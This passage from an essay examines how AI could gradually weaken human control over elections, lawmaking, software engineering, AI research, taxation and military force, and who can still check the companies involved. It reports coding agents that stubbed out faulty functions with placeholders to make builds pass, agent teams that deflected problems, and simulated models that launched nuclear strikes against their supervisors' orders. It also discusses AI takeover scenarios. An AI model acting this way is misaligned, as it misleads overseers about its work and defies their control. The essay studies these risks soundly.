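The experiment is good evidence against the fear that a company could quietly change a country's politics with one hidden instruction. It is weaker evidence about voters who ask for advice, since they start the conversation themselves. If 10% of voters asked a chatbot how to vote, and every chatbot argued for the same side as effectively as in the open conversation, the overall vote would move by about two points, enough to decide a close election. The real effect would probably be much smaller, because voters have firmer views about well-known candidates than about basic income, and rival companies' chatbots might not favour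 the same side. Voters have less firm views about little-known judicial candidates, so chatbots could sway those votes more easily.

### When lawmakers use the same models

Evidence about lawmakers is much thinner. Sharma and colleagues mention that members of Britain's House of Commons appear to use AI assistants to help write speeches. A member who does this but would have voted with the party anyway gives up little authority. It would matter more if members relied on an assistant to tell them what a bill does when deciding how to vote.

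If many voters or lawmakers asked the same model, they could lose some of the benefit of deciding as a group. *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) raises this concern using Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority votes. Suppose each member of a committee has a 60% chance of judging correctly whether a bill will work. If five members judge independently, the majority will be right about 68% of the time, and with 101 members, about 98%. If all 101 follow one model that is right 60% of the time, the majority will be right only 60% of the time.

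Lawmakers already share party leaders, newspapers and lobbyists, so their judgments are never fully independent. But their conversations with an assistant are private, so opponents cannot point out its mistakes. Assistants could also divide lawmakers if they mostly agree with whoever is asking, as they often did in the conversations that Sharma and colleagues examined. Members of rival parties could then each become more certain that they were right.

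### Too many comments to read

People also influence governments between elections by commenting on proposed rules, filing appeals and requesting records. The effort this takes has kept the number of submissions low enough for officials to read them. AI removes most of that effort. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite studies that found language models could produce enough submissions to overwhelm a public consultation.

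If an agency receives 400 comments on a proposed rule and an official spends ten minutes on each, reading them takes 67 hours. If AI helps campaigners send 40,000 different comments, reading them would take one official about four years. The agency can no longer easily tell whether 40,000 people care about the rule or one person does. Anyone who writes a single comment is also less likely to be heard, which gives them a reason to send more.

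Campaigners have already overloaded public offices without AI. After the 2020 American election, activists coordinated a flood of requests for public records. Maricopa County, Arizona, had to move substantial staff time from running elections to finding documents. Each requester had a legal right to ask, and officials often have a duty to respond.

An agency could make it harder to comment, for example by checking everyone's identity, but this would also deter some residents. Or it could use AI to sort and summarise the comments. The software would then influence which arguments officials see, which is a form of agenda control. Either way, people's comments could have less effect even if they kept the right to comment.

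### Better information and easier participation

The same tools could give people more influence. In *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), Anthropic argues that accurate and impartial answers about elections can help the democratic process. The company has a commercial interest in this view, but it is plausible. Without a chatbot, a voter who faces a dozen unfamiliar judges may guess, follow a party label or leave that part of the ballot blank. It is fairer to compare chatbot advice with those choices than with the choices of a perfectly informed voter. Stanford University's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes plans to make that comparison, using a nonpartisan assistant that draws on official ballot data.

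Persuasion can also correct false beliefs. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. This effect was larger than the one the open conversation in their own study had on opinions about basic income.

The effort of writing to an agency discourages frivolous comments, but it also discourages people who work long hours, write with difficulty or do not know what officials need to hear. Companies can pay lawyers to respond. An assistant that helps a resident explain how a proposed road would affect her street gives her more influence, provided she checks that the comment expresses her view. This help is not equally available to everyone, though. In the nonprofit's test, 32% of Spanish questions about voting produced a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same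 questions in English.

### When advice changes what people want

| Test | Voters | Lawmakers and public consultations |
|---|---|---|
| Override | Voters can ignore any advice in the polling booth. | Members can rewrite a speech, and officials can reject an AI summary. |
| Time | Most can check an answer before they vote, but may discover a wrong deadline too late. | Officials cannot read tens of thousands of comments before they must decide. |
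| Options | A chatbot selects which facts, and sometimes which candidates, to mention. | Software that sorts comments influences which ones officials read. |
| Appeal | Election offices can correct a wrong date, but nobody reviews one-sided private advice. | Someone whose comment the software buried may never find out. |
| Return | Voters can still use newspapers, voter guides and friends. | Officials could read every comment again only if the number fell. |
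| Response | Votes still decide who wins. | Comments have less effect when officials cannot tell how many people wrote them. |

Voters do well on most of these tests, but the Response test has a weakness when voters take advice from chatbots, because it assumes that people's wants are their own. If a chatbot persuaded a million people to support a candidate and the candidate won, the election would still pass that test.

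Voters could protect themselves by writing down their preference and their reasons before they ask a chatbot, as Boudreaux does with his own ideas. Outsiders could also ask each chatbot the same political questions every week and look for sudden changes in the answers. Velez and colleagues recommend audits of this kind, because hidden persuasion has to appear somewhere in what a chatbot writes. An audit would be less likely to catch a bias present from the start, or an assistant that agreed with each person who asked.

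## Software written and checked by AI

Software engineers often hand over the whole job to AI agents, which write the code, test it and review each other's work. This goes further than taking a chatbot's advice on how to vote, because the voter still has to cast the vote. Delegation has probably gone furthest inside AI companies, whose staff use current agents to help build the next ones.

### Who writes, reviews and approves

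Before AI agents, an engineer would change a program and run tests, which are short programs that check whether the software still does what it should. A colleague then read the change, and someone responsible for the project merged it into the official version. Each of these people had a chance to notice a mistake.

An engineer working with agents describes a change, one agent writes and tests it, and another may review it. The engineer then reads as much of the result as time allows and decides whether to merge it. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, reports that nearly everyone at OpenAI uses Codex, the company's coding agent. More than 10% of Codex users run at least three agents at once at some point each week. In June 2026 the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as much text with Codex and ChatGPT as in November 2025. If reading all of it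 had taken six minutes a day in November, it would have taken more than five hours a day in June. Much of that text is probably intermediate work that nobody needs to read, but engineers have to decide which parts they can skip.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had built an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI says people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a model.

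### One engineer and a million lines

Bun is a widely used program for running and testing JavaScript code. Jarred Sumner spent a year writing its first version by hand in a language called Zig. Zig leaves programmers to release memory themselves, and their mistakes kept causing leaks and crashes. Another language, Rust, catches many of these mistakes before the program runs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he used Anthropic's Claude to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days, or about 49,000 lines a day.

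He first spent three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. He read the guide and tried the method on three files before moving on to all 1,448. One agent translated each file and two others looked for faults. The reviewers saw only the new code, not the first agent's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. Another agent then made the corrections. At peak, about 64 agents were working at once.

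The finished change added 1,009,272 lines. An engineer who reviewed 500 lines an hour would need about 2,000 hours, or a working year, to read them all. In 11 eight-hour days, the engineer would get through 44,000 lines, about 4% of the total.

Sumner read a lot of the code alongside the original, but he mostly checked the process. For example, when he asked the agents to make every part of the program compile, they replaced some faulty functions with empty placeholders and wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours.

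Sumner relied on Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks, for everything he could not read. The tests were written in TypeScript, so they could check the Rust version as well as the Zig one. He confirmed that they were really running and merged the code once they had all passed.

The tests missed at least 19 new faults, all since fixed. In one case, a line looked almost the same in both languages, but Rust removed it from the version that users run, which broke a feature that updates web pages during development. In another, an agent set a limit on the number of file names, and a comment marked it as temporary, but it stayed in the code until real projects hit it. The new version also fixed 128 old bugs, so users may well be better off overall.

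Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so it benefits from a success story. But others can check whether the program works. Willison (2026) examined a copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and found the Rust version of Bun inside it. Sumner says hardly anyone noticed the switch.

Bun was unusually easy to check because the old version showed what the new one should do. New software has no earlier version to compare it with. If agents write both the program and its tests, they can make the same mistake in both, and the tests will pass.

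### When agents check each other

A second reviewer that misses the same bugs as the first adds little, as does a majority vote when every lawmaker follows the same AI model. If two reviewers each miss 20% of bugs, 4% get past both when their mistakes are independent, and 20% when they are identical. Sumner's reviewing agents all ran on Claude, so they probably tended to miss some of the same bugs, though the extent of the overlap can't be measured from the 19 known faults.

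Agents may also check less because other agents are present. Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied why teams of agents can act less safely than a single agent. On software and consulting tasks, much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, with agents in teams checking less and more often ignoring or deflecting problems. Group chats and mutual critique did not reliably help. Teams did better when one agent was named safety lead, or when a coordinating agent published a safety specification.

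This result suggests that simply adding reviewers to a team is a poor safeguard. Sumner's arrangement partly resembled the measures that worked, since his reviewing agents wrote no code and their only job was to find faults. He also made the final decision himself, so a person was always responsible if every agent missed a problem.

### How long a task AI can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures their ability by a time horizon: the length of task, in skilled human time, that a model completes half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months. If that pace continued for a year, the horizon would be:

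27 × 2^(12 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 270 hours

That is nearly seven working weeks.

The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's earlier data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But plausible errors in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

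Agents do worse on the work that AI companies give them. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That is close to METR's 50% standard, but the tasks are about a tenth as long. The gap is wider when people need more reliability. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) calculates that, at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of the delegated tasks may have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses.

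Performance also varies greatly between kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs trained models. An engineer who has seen agents do well at one job can therefore easily trust them too much with another.

### Judging research

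Engineers can delegate more safely when they can test whether the work is right. In Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues' *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents at Anthropic worked as alignment researchers and reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

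The agents could measure whether a method reduced a failure. Deciding which research is worth doing is harder, because the answer may take years to emerge. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better proposal in 92 pairs of safety research proposals. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Guessing would give 50%. With only 92 pairs, the model's true rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 70%, so even the best model may have done little better than guessing. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and a third scored below it.

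Experts' labels are an imperfect standard, since humans matched them only about three-quarters of the time. But METR's tests support the same conclusion. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Newer models do "borderline above the bar" work on such tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago.

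People therefore still have an advantage in choosing what to build or study. But if agents produce ten times as many results and people have no more time to judge them, companies will be tempted to select those with the best scores. This is Christiano's worry about measurable goals, applied to research.

### Managers with more power, or people who approve what they cannot judge

On one reading, engineers have become managers and can do more than before. Sumner chose the language and the plan, corrected the agents' methods and decided when to merge. He estimates that the work would have taken three engineers a year without AI, and says Bun would never have attempted it. Before AI, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, a rewrite planned for nine months could take more than two years because engineers kept adding features to the old version. Managers in other trades don't read every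 page their staff produce either.

AI can make earlier decisions easier to reverse. Software developer Mitchell Hashimoto, whom Willison quotes, argues that programming languages lock projects in less and less, since Bun could probably switch to another language within a week or two. But the switch would require AI agents, so a team that relies on this freedom depends less on its language and more on whoever supplies the agents.

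On the other reading, engineers approve work they cannot judge. When a million lines of code pass every test, an engineer who has read 4% of them has few grounds for rejecting them. Sumner could spot bad workarounds partly because he had written the original by hand. An engineer who has only ever supervised agents will not have that experience, much as a pathologist who sees few ordinary samples may lose diagnostic skill.

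The first reading fits Sumner better, because he repeatedly noticed problems and changed what the agents did. No one knows whether it fits most engineers. Companies could find out by planting bugs that the tests miss and measuring how many the engineers catch. They could also compare engineers who learned to program before agents were available with those who learned afterwards. If the second group caught far fewer bugs, companies would be losing the people who can supervise the work, whatever happened to engineers' wages.

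### Who can check the companies

Control is a harder problem at AI companies because agents there help build their own successors. METR spent 11 weeks examining this at Anthropic in 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

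Outsiders cannot easily check these conclusions. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still disagree in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

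| Test | The Bun port | Research at AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Override | Sumner rejected bad workarounds and changed the agents' instructions. | OpenAI says people decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a model. |
| Time | Reading the code would have taken one engineer about a year. | Faster progress leaves less time to judge each new model. |
| Options | Sumner chose the plan, though Claude drafted the translation guide. | People set priorities, while agents can also propose methods. |
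| Appeal | Users can report faults, and the team has fixed all 19 known ones. | METR can object publicly, but Anthropic can redact the evidence. |
| Return | The new code closely follows the old, so the team could still maintain it by hand. | Researchers could work without agents, but their company would risk falling behind. |
| Response | Memory leaks fell, as Sumner intended. | Companies can still redirect their research, but the public has little direct say. |

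Sumner fails the Time test but passes most of these tests, because he could rely on tests that existed before the agents started. AI companies have no equivalent for deciding whether a new model is safe to build and release, which is the question that matters most to everyone else. People have to judge that for themselves, and companies competing to move faster hold most of the evidence they need.

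## How far governments depend on citizens' work, taxes and service

Governments could order AI companies to hand over evidence that the companies now keep private. Whether they would use that power for ordinary people depends on why governments serve ordinary people at all. Elections, courts and officials' consciences are part of the reason. Kulveit and colleagues argue that another part is implicit control, which people have because a state needs them to work, pay taxes and fight, and so must avoid letting too many of them become destitute or rebellious.

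There is some historical evidence that people gain bargaining power when their government needs their money or service. English kings who wanted money for wars had to ask parliaments for it, and parliaments asked for concessions in return. In 1918, after conscripting millions of men, Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and many women over 30. But a government can stop people from using that power. The Soviet Union needed its citizens' labour and military service as much as any state did, and it never let them choose their government.

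### Oil states as a test

Some governments already collect little tax from their people. In 1970 the economist Hossein Mahdavy described Iran as a rentier state, one that gets much of its income from abroad, mainly by selling oil. According to the rentier-state thesis, such a government has less need to bargain with its citizens. It can win their support with public jobs and cheap fuel, and pay for a large police force if that fails.

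The political scientist Michael Ross tested the thesis in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. Countries that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for income, and the pattern also held outside the Middle East. He found some evidence that low taxes and generous spending were responsible, and some that governments used oil money for repression. He also found signs that oil made countries rich without moving people into the skilled industrial and service jobs that often come before democracy. This last explanation is closest to the argument about AI because it concerns people's work and not only their taxes.

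Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed the result in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Comparing Saudi Arabia with Denmark cannot show the effect of oil, because Saudi Arabia was already an absolute monarchy when prospectors found oil there in 1938. Haber and Menaldo instead followed countries over long periods, in some cases back to the nineteenth century, and tested whether each became less democratic as it relied more on oil, gas and minerals. They found no such tendency, and some of their results linked resources to more democracy.

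Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied in 2014 that oil's effect depends on the period. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil. Governments then nationalised the industry and began to collect the money themselves. Andersen and Ross found that oil-rich autocracies became less likely to turn into democracies after that change. This fits the thesis, since a government can stop depending on taxpayers only once it controls the alternative income. But the claim is narrower than Ross's original one, and he made it after seeing the data that contradicted the original.

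Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. The evidence therefore suggests that a government's independence from taxpayers helps rulers stay in power more than it destroys working institutions. This is mildly reassuring for democracies that adopt AI, but less so for people in countries with weak institutions.

The Gulf monarchies complicate the argument in another way. They give citizens free health care and secure public jobs, though they hardly need their citizens' taxes. The migrants who do most of the work have far fewer rights. Employers there need migrants as a group but can easily replace any one of them, so that need does little for the individual migrant.

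Oil is an imperfect analogy for AI. An oil state still needs some of its own people as officials and soldiers, and it sells to foreign economies that run on human labour, so no oil state is an example of how a government behaves when human work isn't needed anywhere.

### Labour's share of income

The labour share is the part of an economy's income that goes to workers as wages and benefits. Kulveit and colleagues put it at roughly 60% of America's national output and describe it as fairly stable.

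The official labor share series for American businesses outside farming has been less stable. It reached 66.2% in late 1960 (Phillips, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, 2026) and was still 63.9% in early 2000 (Crosby, *A new low for American workers*, 2026). EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) reports a Federal Reserve official's view that the long decline began in 2001. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gives 52.7% for the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. This series covers a different part of the economy from the 60% figure, so the gap between them does not measure a fall.

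AI cannot explain most of the decline in workers' share of US income. That share had already been mostly between 54% and 57% since 2010, more than a decade before ChatGPT. *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) covers an analysis by the economist Gregory Daco, who argues that even the recent productivity gains predate AI.

Workers have also not become poorer in absolute terms. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, hourly pay rose 0.7% after inflation, while output per hour rose 2.4% and nonfinancial companies' profit per unit of output rose 18.7%. Pay rising more slowly than output is consistent with the early stages of relative disempowerment, but also with weak unions or less competition between employers.

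Another weakness of the labour share as a measure of people's influence is that it can fall when their influence hasn't. If every lorry driver took a 10% pay cut, the share would fall, but a drivers' strike would empty shop shelves just as quickly as before.

### What falling wages do to tax revenue

Governments in many countries tax wages more heavily than profits. In 2024 the US federal government raised about half its revenue from individual income tax, much of it on wages, and about a third from payroll taxes. Corporate income tax brought in about a tenth.

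Suppose a country has a total income of $1,000 billion, of which $600 billion is wages and $400 billion is profits. It taxes wages at 30% and profits at 15%, so it collects:

0.30 × 600 + 0.15 × 400 = $240 billion

If machines replace half of the paid work and the money goes to their owners, wages fall to $300 billion and profits rise to $700 billion. Revenue becomes:

0.30 × 300 + 0.15 × 700 = $195 billion

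The government has lost 19% of its revenue, although the country is as rich as before. It could make up the difference by raising the tax on profits from 15% to about 21%.

Growth could also fill the gap. If automation raised profits to $1,200 billion while wages stayed at $300 billion, revenue would be $270 billion, more than the government started with. But wage earners would supply only a third of it, down from three-quarters. The hypothesis predicts trouble from this smaller share, despite the higher total, because the government would have more reason to please the owners of machines than to please workers, especially if the owners could move abroad.

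### Jobs and pay so far

AI's ability to do paid work has grown much faster than its measured effect on employment. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025. It tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, and measures how often the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at the time met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for two other leading models.

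The index covers only digital projects, so it leaves out nursing, plumbing and other jobs that must be done in person. It also measures what an AI agent can do, but employers still have to decide whether to use one.

Early studies mostly found that AI had small effects on workers. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records, and reported in 2025 that chatbots had not detectably changed pay or hours in any of 11 occupations. But Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in American payroll data the same year that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed jobs, while older workers in the same jobs were largely unaffected. Companies may have been hiring fewer beginners without dismissing anyone.

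Evidence from 2026 is still mixed. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) reports that an MIT group studied more than 20 companies and found that workers in the AI applications it examined did more supervising and less manual operation, with no consistent change in the skills they needed. Total hours worked in American nonfarm businesses rose 0.2% in the year to the third quarter, while output rose 2.6%. Output is therefore growing with hardly any extra labour, but businesses have not yet cut much of the labour they already used.

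### Why wages could rise before they collapse

Steady wages are weak evidence that workers will remain necessary. In the model in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024), wages can grow for years and then collapse before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any work a person can.

To illustrate the mechanism, suppose that building a house in a small town takes ten different tasks, each of which takes one worker a day. The town has 100 workers, so it builds ten houses a day, and each worker earns a tenth of a house. It also has machines that could do 200 tasks a day, but at first nobody knows how to automate any of the work.

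Once machines can do five of the tasks, the workers do the other five, and the town builds 20 houses a day. The town has more machines than it needs, so their owners can charge only a little for them, and a worker's pay can double to nearly a fifth of a house.

Then engineers automate four more tasks. People and machines together can now do 300 tasks a day, enough to build 30 houses. The one task that still needs people employs only 30 workers, so the other 70 have to compete with machines. Those 70 would rather have one of the 30 jobs machines can't do, and this competition lowers everyone's pay until it matches what a machine earns for a day's task, a tenth of a house. Wages have halved, even though people are still needed for one task and the town is building more houses than ever.

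If the town then bought enough machines to do 1,000 tasks a day, workers would become scarce again. They could finish 100 houses a day, and their pay could rise to nearly a whole house. Automating the tenth task would cut their pay back to a tenth of a house. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes this as a race between automation, which lowers wages, and the accumulation of machines, which raises them.

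Korinek and Suh simulate four versions of the race between automation and investment. With business as usual, output grows by about 2% a year and wages roughly keep up with the returns to capital. If AI takes over all tasks within 20 years, wages grow slightly and then collapse, and the economy eventually grows by 18% a year. If AI takes over within five years, wages collapse after about three. In the fourth version, a burst of automation lowers wages, but progress then slows, investment catches up and wages recover.

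Korinek and Suh choose the speed of automation themselves, so the model does not predict which version will happen. But it shows why voters might see no reason to act in time. In the 20-year version, wages do not fall during the first years, so the statistics would contradict a politician who campaigned on falling wages then.

### Whether people could live on capital instead

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a response to Kulveit and colleagues, Tom Davidson argues that a collapse in wages need not end human power if people own the machines. He accepts that people may stop earning wages, but somebody still has to receive the income from production. If AIs earn nothing, that income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AIs earn wages, companies can keep making copies until competition pushes an AI's pay down to the cost of its computing, leaving it nothing to save. If AIs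 somehow still prosper, a government can tax their income at more than 50% and give the money to people.

The same reasoning applies to the people in charge. A few dozen leaders of governments and AI companies would have loyal AI advisers telling them truthfully where events were heading. Davidson doubts that such a small group, knowing this, would keep competing until they lost power. They would deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier, and AI could help them reach agreements.

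Davidson makes two large exceptions. Misaligned AI, which does not do what its owners want, could defeat all of these safeguards, and capital ownership is so unequal that a few people could end up with nearly all the power. He thinks either is about ten times as likely as a future in which AI follows its operators' wishes and everyone, including the elite, still loses power. He also thinks handing decisions to a well-aligned AI could be wise, since people are often selfish and incompetent, and he thinks a gradual problem leaves time to respond.

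Jan Kulveit replied that owning capital and controlling it are different. Shares and savings are worth something only while a state enforces property rights, and a tax on AI helps people only while the state chooses to collect it and pass it on. Income could also be collected in people's name without them having any say in it. Britain's tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the King no longer decides what it collects or how the government spends the money.

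Davidson asked why this would be different from today, when people's savings already depend on the state. One reply was that people who lose their savings can still work. Suppose one woman earns $40,000 a year and has $100,000 in the bank, while another lives on $40,000 a year in dividends from $1 million of shares. If the state confiscated the bank savings and the shares, the first woman would still have her salary, but the second would have no income.

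Davidson suggests that a government could give everyone a one-time grant of capital and let them spend only the returns, so that nobody would depend on a yearly decision to pay them. This would be safer than a yearly benefit, though a later government could still repeal it. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that he expects people on a state income to become something like full-time activists, because lobbying for a larger payment would be their only way to get ahead.

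### Where the disagreement rests

Part of the dispute is about what "aligned" means. Kulveit argues that an AI can do what its developer wants and still contribute to disempowerment, because government AIs will serve the government as an institution rather than the people who nominally run it. If these AIs served the president personally, a republic would have become a dictatorship. Davidson asks why officials would not notice an AI pushing them aside and respond by changing its goals.

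One commenter objected that the kings noticed they were losing power: Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and later monarchs gave way partly because they knew what had happened to him. If that is right, rulers resist until someone forces them to yield, which supports Davidson. But Kulveit's point about the tax authority holds however the kings lost power, because a ruler's name can stay on an institution for centuries after the ruler stops controlling it.

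In the exchange, Krueger and Duvenaud add reasons why even well-advised leaders might give up control. A leader might knowingly accept a century of wealth and power in return for letting an AI take over afterwards, and rivals would then have to accept similar bargains to keep up. Leaders who wanted to cooperate could fail to agree on how to share the gains. The most obedient AI might perform worse than a less obedient one, which would put whoever used it at a competitive disadvantage. Presidents also already choose bad advisers when good ones are available.

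Davidson tried to make the strongest case against his own view and found it more convincing than he expected. In this scenario, people come to prefer AIs that flatter them, companies stop selling the ones that deliver bad news, and the people who still want the truth are too few to win a vote. He still thinks this outcome is unlikely, because companies would have strong reasons to keep honest models for their own use.

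Both sides accept that most people could lose their influence. They disagree about whether a small elite would keep its influence, which depends on how hard its members would have to compete and how well they could cooperate. Davidson's case is a good reply to the claim that all humans would lose control, but ordinary citizens can take little reassurance from it. Whether an elite keeps its influence may matter less to someone living on state payments than whether anyone with power still has a reason to listen to them.

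### Soldiers who can refuse

Governments need people for force as well as money, and soldiers can refuse an order. In August 1991 a coup in Moscow collapsed after commanders, including those of an elite KGB unit, declined to storm the Russian parliament. Refusal is not a reliable check, because it works only when too many people refuse for the government to replace them. In Beijing in 1989 a Chinese general refused to lead his troops against protesters in Tiananmen Square, and the government sent the army in without him.

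A single officer can also stop a machine's mistake. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, declared a false alarm instead of reporting an attack as procedure required. He was right, because the satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) ask whether a military AI system could allow for that kind of disobedience, and whether anyone should build one that could not.

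AI systems can disobey too, but not necessarily by holding back. Fujimoto and Benz cite simulations in which some language models, all now old, launched nuclear strikes in defiance of their supervisor's commands. A developer could train a model to refuse unlawful orders. But whoever controls the training could later remove that refusal from every copy at once, while a general who wants to overcome soldiers' consciences has to persuade or replace them one by one.

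The best-known account of people approving targets that AI proposed comes from Gaza. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call published an investigation by Yuval Abraham, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They described a system called Lavender, which rated residents by how likely they were to belong to an armed group and at one point had marked as many as 37,000 people. Officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. They also said the army knew from checking a sample by hand that the system was wrong about 10% of the time.

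The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must examine each target independently.

If the officers' account is right, the review could catch almost none of the errors that mattered. At a 10% error rate, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people did not belong on the list, and checking for a man's voice would reveal a mistake only when the system had picked a woman. Commanders could probably have required a longer check, since an officer who approved 50 names a day at 20 seconds each would spend only 17 minutes on them. The commanders kept their authority over the system and used it to accept a quick check. Someone still had to approve each name, but nobody needed the officers' judgement, so they had become replaceable in the same way as Robodebt's caseworkers.

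Competition makes such a choice more tempting, because an army that reviews each target for an hour will fear one that takes 20 seconds. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that rival countries might therefore insist that each other's weapons stay under human control, since each has more to fear from an enemy's autonomous weapons than from the enemy's officers. Such an agreement would be difficult to verify, because inspectors can count missiles but can't tell from a signature on a target list whether the review took 20 seconds or an hour.

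### Citizens' hold on the state

| Test | Taxes and public spending | AI-proposed military targets |
|---|---|---|
| Override | Voters can replace a government, and legislators can change what it taxes. | Officers could reject a name, but reportedly checked little beyond the target's sex. |
| Time | America's labour share has fallen over decades. In Korinek and Suh's fastest version, wages collapse in about three years. | Officers described spending about 20 seconds on a name. |
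| Options | Legislators choose the taxes, but owners who can move abroad limit what they can charge. | Software proposes the people whom officers consider. |
| Appeal | Taxpayers and benefit claimants can go to court. | People on the list cannot contest it before a strike. |
| Return | Governments could tax profits more, or hire people again while enough of them have the skills. | Analysts could pick targets by hand, but more slowly. |
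| Response | Oil states give mixed evidence that governments listen less when they need fewer taxpayers. | Commanders can tighten the checks at once, but the people at risk have no say. |

For governments, the Return test is most revealing in reverse, when it is used to check whether the state could work without its people. No large state could today. Much of the tax revenue still comes from wages, people work about as many hours as they did a year ago, and armies still need soldiers. Citizens therefore still have most of the implicit control that the hypothesis says they could lose. They would be wise to settle who owns the machines, and who may order them to fire, while citizens can still stop a government by striking or refusing to cooperate.

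## Which institutions lose human control first

Citizens still have most of their control over the state, but other institutions have already handed a good deal of work and judgement to software. In the table below, "yes" means people mostly keep the power being tested, and "no" means they have mostly lost it. "Partly" often means owners or officials kept the power but the people affected could not use it.

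| Case | Override | Time | Options | Appeal | Return | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock and futures trading | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Yes |
| Rents and fuel prices | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Partly |
| Welfare agencies | No | No | No | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Courts (risk scores) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| News | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
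| Political advice | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Partly |
| Software | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Taxes and military force | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |

These judgements are rough, and a careful reader could disagree with several. For example, AI-drafted rulings would probably do worse than risk scores, but nobody knows how closely judges read the drafts.

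No case clearly passes the Appeal test or clearly fails the Response test. In nearly every case someone can still change what the software does, but that person is usually an owner, minister or executive whom the people affected struggle to reach.

More institutions pass the return test, which is whether people could take the work back, than any other test, but some may later fail it as people lose their old skills. Trading, where firms automated early and thoroughly, already fails it.

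### Losing decisions and losing the rules

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It adds that people can lose control at one level and keep it at a higher one. For example, a council that no longer decides individual permits still controls them if it can rewrite the rules and the decisions change as a result.

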